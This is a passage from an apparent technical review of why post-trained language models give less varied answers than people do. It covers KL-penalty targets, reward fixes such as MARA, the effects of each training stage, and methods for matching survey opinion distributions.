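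The second half of the human responses covered about 89% of the reference on each of three tasks: uses for everyday objects, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. Five open models of at most 32 billion parameters covered an average of 50%, 55% and 53% at temperature 1, and 21%, 22% and 40% at temperature 0.3. The higher temperature also produced more responses unlike anything a person wrote. The models missed unusual human responses most often. In the fan fiction, these included fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Adding responses from more models increased coverage by less each time.

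All of these results depend on a reader or a computer judging similarity. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided this by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. They also gave 121 other words, so a test of coverage alone would have made their answers look varied.

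Older psychology experiments had asked people to list members of 20 of these categories. Parikh compared each person's first answer with the models' answers. On average, the most popular answer made up 36% of people's answers and 69% of models' answers. "Oak" was the first answer for 31% of people. Because each model answered eight times and each person counted once, Parikh also compared them with one vote per model, using the 14 categories with full human data. In that comparison, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

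The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many items as they could. Their answers were also more concentrated than the models' in two of the 20 categories, narrowly for occupations and widely for countries, where 66% named the United States. But a gap as large as 2.2 against 8.9 is unlikely to come only from the difference in procedure. Word frequency doesn't explain the models' favorites either. If the models chose among their answers in proportion to how common the words are in text, they would pick the favorite about 12% of the time on average, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed.

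Naming a tree takes little imagination, so the census is not direct evidence about stories. But it measures the share of the most common answer among models and among people, which is the information required for a population-wide limit. Under that limit, "oak" could make up no more than about 31% of answers.

### Banning the favorites

The census suggests that forbidding the most common answer will lead models to agree on the next most common one. Of the condiment answers that weren't "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

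Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested bans and other remedies on 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Left alone, the models overused names such as Elara and Elias. In the French stories, 16.6% of named characters were called Leo, a name that 0.7% of French babies receive. The study's main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. If name i appears c_i times among N characters, this is

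Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Without any remedy, the chance of a match averaged 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would produce. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Telling each model to avoid a list of the 20 names it used most cut the chance to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining matches involved new names that the models had begun to overuse. Google's Gemma, for example, started naming characters Hemlock.

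Mozo Quesada and colleagues emphasize this displacement, though the ban still removed more than three quarters of the matches. Its larger drawback was that it made the names less natural. The share of characters whose names appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20% in English stories, and the equivalent share fell from 43% to 9% in German ones.

The paper's method has the model write a story with placeholders and propose five sets of names, with a probability for each (verbalized sampling). A program then counts the names in earlier stories and chooses a set without overused ones. This cut the chance of a match to 0.4% and kept 44% of the English names within the birth records. Without the counter, the method still removed 89% of the original concentration, but Elara remained one model's most common name across all 209 stories. A model that handles each request separately has no record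 of what other users received, so limiting repetition across users requires the system to keep one.

The strictest setting reuses names less often than human authors do. Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not settle which level is right, but suggest penalizing a name only when it recurs more often than people reuse names. The human rate could come from human stories written from the same prompts, but not from birth records, because a novel set in 1920 and one set on Mars need different names.

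Readers may not notice the change. Three annotators compared 44 pairs of stories and showed no significant preference between this method's stories and the untreated ones, though such a small test could miss a real difference. Varying the characters' names also doesn't make the plots more varied. Without the picture prompts used in the main experiment, the models wrote stories that were more alike, regardless of the names.

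### When everyone uses the same model

Similar responses to different users matter most if people adopt what models suggest. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* summarizes three experiments from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same loss of variety in ideas people produced with ChatGPT, and Padmakumar and He found it in essays co-written with an early OpenAI model. One likely reason, according to a review in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), is that a model proposes similar ideas to different users.

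Making each idea more original doesn't necessarily make the set of ideas more diverse. In *IDEAFix* (2026), certain prompts raised the novelty of individual ideas, but the models' solutions remained similar overall and leaned heavily toward digital technology. Simulating different writers also falls short of human diversity. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) gave models the backgrounds of real writers and asked for metaphors, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered 75.3% of the human group's diversity.

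This is good evidence that shared models can reduce collective variety, but weaker evidence of harm to readers, who might not mind. It also doesn't show that the loss will last. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that competition encourages variety, because a writer gains little from publishing what everyone else has published.

A small example shows how this affects the target. Suppose one story idea is worth 1 and another 0.8, and writers who use the same idea split its value equally. A lone writer should always use the better idea. If two writers both do so, they produce a total value of 1. If each instead picks the better idea with probability p, the total expected value is

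1 − (1 − p)² + 0.8(1 − p²)

This peaks at 1.36 when p = 0.56. With ten writers, the best p is 0.51, which is almost equal weight. So as more people compete with the same ideas, the ideal distribution moves from always giving the best answer toward giving all good answers equally often.

Competition alone produces slightly less than the best possible total. Neither writer has a reason to change strategy when p = 0.67, which gives a total of 1.33. Raghavan proves more generally that stronger competition produces more variety, but less than would be best for everyone. The proof assumes that all users want the same thing, that duplicates lower its value, and that users can spread out a model's answers but not change their ranking. It wouldn't apply where people benefit from similar work, as fans of a genre with strict conventions might.

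Raghavan also had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The best-performing model changed with the number of players. A company that chooses a writing model by grading one draft at a time could therefore pick the wrong one if thousands of its customers submit to the same magazines.

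## Why ordinary post-training narrows a model's answers

Most post-training also scores each response by itself, using a reward model or an automatic checker, so the model gets no credit for varying its answers to the same prompt.

In an early comparison published in 2024, Sorensen and colleagues put questions from GlobalOpinionQA to base models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families and to the assistants built from them. They then measured how far the answers were from those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. On the American answers, the Jensen–Shannon distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The GPT-3 exception may mean little, because OpenAI had replaced the original models and nobody outside the company could confirm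 that one version was trained from the other.

The base models were also poor matches. Every base model was at least 0.33 from both the Japanese and American publics, which were only 0.26 from each other. Post-training made the match worse, but the comparison could not show which part of post-training was responsible.

### The target inside the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target distribution, whether or not anyone chose it. Let R(y) be the reward for response y, π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model gives that response, and π(y) the probability after training. Training tries to maximize

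J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets how much it counts. Four steps give the distribution that a perfect training run would reach:

1. Put everything under one sum and take out −β: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − R(y)/β].
2. Since R(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), merge the two terms: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)]).
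3. The quantities in square brackets are positive but don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each by it, which gives a proper distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.
4. Substitute π* into the second step: J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So J is highest when π equals π*:

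π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as belief updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The usual form of DPO has the same target distribution.

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

The table shows how many times as likely a is as b after perfect training.

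| Starting ratio of a to b | Reward of a minus reward of b | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 9:1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1:9 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | about 2,400 |

In the top row, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability as β shrinks. In the middle row, the two answers are equally good and β has no effect, so the rarer one stays rare. In the bottom row, the better answer starts out rarer, and it overtakes the other only when β falls below 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046.

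Suppose a base model splits its answers on car-free streets 50/30/20, with arguments for exemptions making up the 30%, and a reward model scores those arguments 0.1 higher than the other answers. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, training to the optimum changes the split to 33/54/13. At β = 0.01, the model argues for exemptions more than 99.9% of the time.

Under the same formula, π* gives every answer some probability if the starting model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty therefore prevents collapse. This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with a probability above zero may still appear only once in 22,000 responses, so almost no user will see it.

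### Changing the reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a model that loses variety has often correctly solved the problem developers set. With the KL penalty weight (β) at 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another. More computing power or a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that narrow range of answers.

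Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the formula gives all good answers the same probability. It works on each batch of sampled responses:

1. Choose a threshold, and count every response whose reward reaches it as good.
2. Among the good responses, pick the one the starting model was most likely to give. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with R(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

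Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities in a 9:1 ratio, each has a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. The common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward. The rarer answer's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. In the formula, the extra 0.22 multiplies the rarer answer's probability by nine relative to the common answer's, so the two become equally likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

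Results on open-ended chat were weaker. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer after GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. With MARA, the average was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Scores from a reward model not used in training also improved, from 1.32 to 1.45 and 1.60, but diversity measured by embeddings did not improve.

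MARA equalizes exact responses, not ideas, so an idea with many good wordings still gets more weight than an idea with few. Equal weight is also the wrong target for a simulated survey. The same algebra can produce other ratios, though. To give a and b target shares T(a) and T(b), the rewards must satisfy

R(a) − R(b) = β [ln(T(a) / T(b)) − ln(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))]

### The dispute over the direction of KL

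The formula doesn't fully explain the experiment with "1" and "2". Both answers earned the same reward, so the target kept the starting model's ratio between them. Most runs collapsed onto "1", which the starting model favored, but not all did. A run that ends with only "2" has moved away from its target, so something in the training process must also reduce variety.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the KL divergence. Step 4 of the derivation shows that training minimizes KL(π‖π*), the *reverse* KL, where the model comes first. The *forward* KL is KL(π*‖π). The two punish different mistakes. Take a target of 50/30/20:

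| Model's answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5 / 37.5 / 0, so one answer is missing | 0.22 | infinite |
| 45 / 27 / 18, plus 10% on an answer outside the target | infinite | 0.11 |

A model that can't match the target distribution exactly will tend to drop acceptable answers when trained with reverse KL and to add unacceptable ones when trained with forward KL.

Kruszewski and colleagues set an explicit target for problems with checkable answers. They take the base model's distribution, remove the wrong answers and rescale the rest, so correct answers keep their original relative probabilities. The target of ordinary reinforcement learning approaches the same distribution as β approaches zero. They conclude that the cause of lost diversity lies in the reverse KL, "not in the target distribution itself". Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward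 KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check, then tested on 200 new problems. GRPO without a KL penalty raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the original model did better once each had 16 attempts. On one problem, 16 proofs from the GRPO model were identical. α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved the most problems in 256 attempts. With α near 1, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually solved more problems over many attempts. However, a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved variety under GRPO, so variety does not depend only on the direction of the divergence. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and α-DPG is unstable at low α unless the trainer caps its rewards.

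*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, shows how reverse KL can cause collapse. The toy model writes three-symbol sequences, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. It chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the third. But it can learn to repeat one symbol, which is always valid. At β = 0.2, three repetitive sequences made up 97% of its output, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence did. With very small β, its TV distance from the filtered target was about 0.67, although the same model could have achieved about 0.37.

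The forward-KL solution kept more variety, but training raised its share of valid sequences only from 35% to 39%, which is a poor result if a wrong answer is harmful.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply to the general argument about direction that the contrast between the two KLs comes from models too simple to match their targets. A flexible model can match its target in either direction, and modern language models are very flexible. They also point out that "forward KL" can refer to two procedures. Kruszewski and colleagues minimize the forward KL to a fixed target. Other developers keep the reward and merely replace the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL penalty, which changes the target to

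π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards still leave a 9:1 ratio at 9:1, so replacing the penalty does not by itself bring back rare answers.

The two sides agree on the derivation but disagree about whether real models can reach their targets and which target is right. In Dymetman's toy example, training with a very small β still collapsed even when the model could represent the target exactly, which suggests that flexibility alone isn't enough. Starting with a larger β greatly reduced the problem. Kruszewski and colleagues think the base model's ratios among correct answers are worth preserving, while GX-Chen and colleagues see those ratios as part of the problem because a good answer that starts out rare stays rare. A developer who wants a 50/30/20 split has no reason to accept either target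 unless the base model already has that split.

### How common answers get more training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer a third explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. During training, a model produces its common answers more often than its rare ones, so the common answers receive more of the reward for being correct.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 45% of the time, an equally correct one 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.5, and both correct answers beat it by 0.5. In Sinha and colleagues' simplified model of training, the push on each answer is its probability times that advantage:

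- common answer: 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225
- rare answer: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

The gap between the answers' probabilities widens even though the answers are equally good. This effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of being correct shrinks toward zero, although Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio of the probabilities back toward its starting value. That pull is weak when the penalty's coefficient, β, is very small, which probably explains some of the collapsed runs in the "1" or "2" experiment.

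An answer can also be common because there are many ways to reach it. In one test, a program moved through a grid toward two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the program reached both endpoints early in training but ended up almost always reaching the one with more paths. Similarly, some positions on an issue have many more natural wordings than others.

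The proposed fix divides each reward by the answer's share of the current group of responses, so a rare correct answer receives a larger reward each time it appears. Without a KL penalty, the answers' probabilities then become proportional to their original rewards, so rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. On three kinds of puzzle with several valid solutions, language models trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% under GRPO.

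Grouping responses by answer is easy for a puzzle but hard for an essay. The method also relies on small samples. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from about 44% of groups of 16 responses, and it can't earn a reward in a group where it doesn't appear.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

The rewards can favor common answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the narrowing to *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer text that feels familiar. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which summarizes their evidence, raters tend to favor the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when two responses are equally correct. More ratings from the same kind of people don't help, because a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reproduce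 the bias.

The KL formula shows how the bias grows during training. Suppose the reward is the response's real quality Q(y) plus a familiarity bonus c ln π_ref(y), where c measures the strength of the bias. The target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(Q(y)/β)

If a model initially gives one of two equally good answers nine times as often as the other, training without the bias keeps the ratio at 9:1 for every β. With the bias, the ratio becomes 81:1 when β equals c and 729:1 when β is half of c. For one-token answers, squaring the ratio from 9:1 to 81:1 has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5.

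*Verbalized sampling*, the technique that supplied alternative character names in the fiction experiment, is meant to work around this narrowing without retraining. A user who asks for one joke about coffee gets the model's most typical one. Zhang and colleagues instead use a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", and the user or a program can then draw one joke from the list. The idea is that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a list with some variety.

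Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. On questions with many correct answers, the answer frequencies were also closer to those in pretraining data.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from the model seeing its earlier answers while writing the next one, and the probabilities may not be the important part of the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers it could think of. On simple questions with many valid answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the valid answers within 100 responses for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 92.8% for GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%, respectively. The percentages can still help a program choose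 from the list, but they are only a stated distribution.

### Which stage removes the variety

Much of the variety in a model's answers may be gone before reinforcement learning and biased ratings, which come late in post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses and measured how different the responses' embeddings were.

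The versions were trained from the same base model in three ways. The Think models first learned from reasoning examples generated by two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the result of that first stage and then learned from examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning, without examples or preference training. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

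| Route | Training on examples | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples, before any rater or reward was involved. DPO removed far more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, probably because the Think models had little left. The figure of −38 also includes a partial recovery, since the Instruct models started from the narrowed Think version and regained some variety from the broader examples.

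These results limit how much theories of reinforcement learning can explain. Olmo's reinforcement-learning stages used no KL penalty and changed average diversity only slightly, although this stage cut the Instruct model's diversity on grade-school mathematics by 37 points. The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks because those models had barely improved, solving 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

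Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among correct responses only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. About 60% remained on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. No such test exists for stories. The effective number of different stories among 16 responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, though an AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On prompts from PRISM, many of them about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity, but embeddings can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

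Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off the Think models' reasoning did not bring variety back on most tasks, and concluded that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. They did not try asking for several answers at once, which helped in the verbalized-sampling experiments. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden formatting markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply also make responses more alike, even at high temperatures.

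Training on examples, like pretraining, rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, so it does not inherently cause a large loss of variety. But when the examples come from two related teacher models, the mixture to match is narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out less varied than the data and others more varied, and that training on examples can move either kind toward the right amount of variety.

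## Getting a model to meet its target

A developer who knows the target can often meet it without changing the model. For the teacher's essays on car-free streets, a program can draw a position at random, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and tell the model to argue for it. Even if post-training has made the model favor one position, it can still write good essays for the other two.

This approach fails when nobody knows the target. For example, if a city wants to simulate residents' answers to a question no pollster has asked, the model has to predict how their opinions are split. The approach also fails when users question the model directly, with no program to draw the answer first. The table lists methods for those cases, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

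| Method | What the developer needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt or example answers | A longer prompt | The prompt |
| Correcting stated percentages | Survey results for a few questions | The prediction, after the model has made it |
| Combining several models | A small model for each community | The prediction, by averaging |
| Training on survey results | Results for thousands of questions, by group | The model's own probabilities |
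| Spectrum Tuning | Samples from many kinds of distribution | The model's own probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning on the distribution | A known target for each training prompt, and many sampled answers | The model's own probabilities |

### Personas and example answers

A *persona prompt* tells a model whose answer to give, for example "Imagine you are a woman". *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without a persona on 92 survey questions about science and health, US public opinion, and values. It used the alignment score based on Wasserstein distance, where 100 is a perfect match. For the five main models, adding a persona raised the average score from 80.1 to 81.1 when the models stated percentages, and left it at 64.0 when the researchers sampled answers.

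These averages include large effects in both directions. On the World Values Survey, a persona raised Claude 3.5's score from 46.5 to 61.0 when the researchers paraphrased each question several times and counted the answers. On the health questions, a persona lowered Mistral Large's score from 72.0 to 63.0 when they repeated the same question. Some of this is probably noise, because they estimated each of these distributions from only five answers. Even if a model matched a 50/30/20 target perfectly, the distribution of five sampled answers would differ from the target by an average TV distance of about 0.25.

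The wording of the persona also matters. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested three wordings on OpinionQA. Llama 3 70B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.138 from people's answers when the prompt gave the person's background as a question and answer, and 0.209 when the prompt told the model to answer "as if" it were that person. The second result was worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.178.

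Adding examples to the prompt did not help much. Suh and colleagues gave each model the real results for five similar questions, but on OpinionQA all four models did worse than with their best persona prompt. They suspect that the required output format, a structured list of percentages, was part of the reason.

### Correcting the stated percentages

A few real survey results can improve a prediction more than a persona does. Kambhatla and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 60/20/20/0 percent split on a question about trust in doctors, when people split 25/50/10/15. Matching the two lists gives four pairs: (60, 25), (20, 50), (20, 10) and (0, 15). They fitted a regression to many such pairs, used it to correct the model's percentages on new questions, and rescaled the results to add up to 100. The correction raised alignment in 94.8% of their tests, by an average of 16.3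 points. One to ten complete survey distributions were usually enough to fit the regression.

The method converts each percentage separately, so it gives the same corrected share to any two answers that the model puts at 20%, even if their real shares are 50% and 10%.

The models may also have contributed little to the gains. On the World Values Survey without personas, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and sampling method had the same corrected score, 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave every option an equal share regardless of the model's percentages. Fitting such a simple rule would take very few examples. The corrected scores varied on the other two surveys, so the models' predictions probably still mattered there.

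A single correction for everyone also improves alignment with some groups while worsening it with others. Averaged over the five models, alignment with Central Africans rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while alignment with Australians and New Zealanders fell from 85.6 to 82.6. A developer with enough data could fit a separate correction for each group, although Kambhatla and colleagues did not test this.

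### Combining several models

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) gets different views from different models. Its six community models are copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on news articles or Reddit posts from the political left, center or right. Each community model writes a comment on the question. The main model then reads one comment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The system averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population, as the citywide 50/30/20 target does with the views of car owners and non-owners.

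However, the accuracy of the average depends on the accuracy of each group's distribution. For example, "Expand broadly" is the most popular answer among both owners and non-owners. If the main model puts all its probability on each group's most popular answer, the combined distribution is 100/0/0.

On GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced ChatGPT's average Jensen–Shannon distance from people's answers from 0.435 to 0.316. It improved the match most for the United States and least for Nigeria, probably because the community models had learned mainly from American sources. Adding one model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, and results for unrelated countries stayed about as good. A developer can therefore improve the match for poorly represented countries without retraining the main model, but has to run several extra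 models for every question.

Suh and colleagues got much worse results when they applied the method to groups within the United States. The method picked the most popular answer more often than a persona prompt did, cutting the error rate from 72.7% to 55.6%. But its Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, far worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. They attribute this partly to the main model's tendency to put almost all its probability on one option, as in the car-free example.

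*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the method assumes each community model represents its community, which is hard to check. People who post about politics on Reddit may differ a great deal from people who hold the same views but never post.

### Training on survey results

Surveys avoid that problem because pollsters choose respondents to represent a population. Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 multiple-choice questions with separate results for 22 groups of Americans. They trained four base models on 3,229 of these questions, all from the Pew Research Center. Each training example pairs a group with a question, and the model assigns a probability to each answer letter. Training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(P_H‖P_M), between the distribution of the group's real answers and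 the model's distribution. This heavily penalizes the model for giving very low probability to answers that people in the group chose.

They tested the models on OpinionQA, which covers different Pew surveys. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the smallest and largest models.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Best persona prompt | 0.173 | 0.138 |
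| Five example results in the prompt | 0.186 | 0.166 |
| Trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| Second sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% compared with each model's best prompt. (Suh and colleagues give the upper figure as 46%, but that doesn't match their results table.) The training worked about as well on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey run by a different institution. A 7-billion-parameter model with this training also beat a model ten times its size without it.

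A large gap remains between the trained models and a second sample of people, and more data would close it slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Extrapolating from this trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao argue that such training mostly fits the distributions in the training set and rarely gives results more accurate than that set. If so, a developer might as well use the survey data directly. Their alternative also trains a model on how answers shift between people of different backgrounds, such as car owners and non-owners.

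Looking up relevant evidence is another way to predict answers to a new question. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, built a system called Evi-DA that estimates how people in a given country would answer:

1. It retrieves related questions from the World Values Survey, with that country's results.
2. It labels each possible answer to the new question with the broad values it expresses, using a scheme developed by the political scientist Christian Welzel.
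3. It writes out a percentage for each answer.

Pham and colleagues trained the models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate value labels and percentages. The models' Jensen–Shannon divergence was up to 44% lower on average than that of strong alternatives, including on surveys from outside the training domain. The models still write out a distribution, so a program has to draw the individual answers from it.

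### Spectrum Tuning

A survey gives a target distribution for each question, but for many tasks a developer has only samples, such as a collection of poems or one person's ratings. Spectrum Tuning, a method Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains directly on samples. Its training data come from Spectrum Suite, which contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, chat preferences, synthetic data and draws from random-number generators.

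The procedure starts from a base model and works on one task at a time:

1. Write a description of the task, followed by many outputs from it in random order. If a task needs a question for each output, include the questions too.
2. In one sequence out of five, leave out the description, so that the model has to work out the task from the outputs.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it. The loss is −ln of the probability it gave the actual output. Descriptions and questions don't count toward the loss, and neither does the first output if the description is missing.
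4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, then move on. Training goes through the data only once.

This loss, called *cross-entropy*, teaches a distribution even though each example contains only one answer. Let T(y) be the true probability of answer y and Q(y) the model's. Over many draws, answer y appears a share T(y) of the time and costs −ln Q(y) each time, so the average loss is

−Σ T(y) ln Q(y) = −Σ T(y) ln T(y) + KL(T‖Q)

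The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is lowest when Q matches T, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer its true probability. If residents split 50/30/20, a model with those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03. A uniform guess has a loss of 1.10, a 90/5/5 split has 1.55, and a model that gives one of the answers zero probability has an infinite loss. Going through the data only once matters because a model that sees the same draws repeatedly can start to memorize them.

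Showing many outputs in a row also trains the model to adapt to whoever produced them. When it predicts a survey respondent's tenth answer, it can lower its loss by using the previous nine to adjust its prediction to that person. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability *in-context steerability*.

Ordinary post-training often makes a model worse at adapting to a particular person or an unfamiliar distribution. Sorensen and colleagues gave base models and the corresponding assistants from three families a series of examples and checked how often each model's top prediction was right. The assistants were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. In the same format, they did better on 8 of 24 comparisons of general ability and worse on 2, so they could still use examples to answer questions with one right answer.

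On data sources not used in training, the tuned models matched target distributions better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. They also gave more than 90% of their probability to valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models. The table shows some results for Gemma 3 12B.

| | Base model | Assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from opinions in GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
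| Divergence when drawing from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Score on following instructions (IFEval) | 43.6% | 80.6% | 40.7% |
| Score on difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 44.8% | 59.2% | 45.8% |

The tuned models also produced a wider variety of valid answers. Given only a description, such as a request for a prime number, tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts. Neither the base model nor the assistant averaged more than 6.2.

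The last two rows of the table show the drawback. Spectrum Tuning improves on the base model but doesn't turn it into an assistant, so a developer would need a second model for ordinary requests. Sorensen and colleagues think the two aims may conflict so deeply that each will always need its own model. The tuned models also try to follow any description, including a harmful one. The experiments stopped at 14 billion parameters, so how well the method works on the largest models is unknown.

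### Rewarding the distribution itself

A developer can use reinforcement learning on the finished assistant instead of starting again from the base model. This is hard because the target describes many answers together, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each one.

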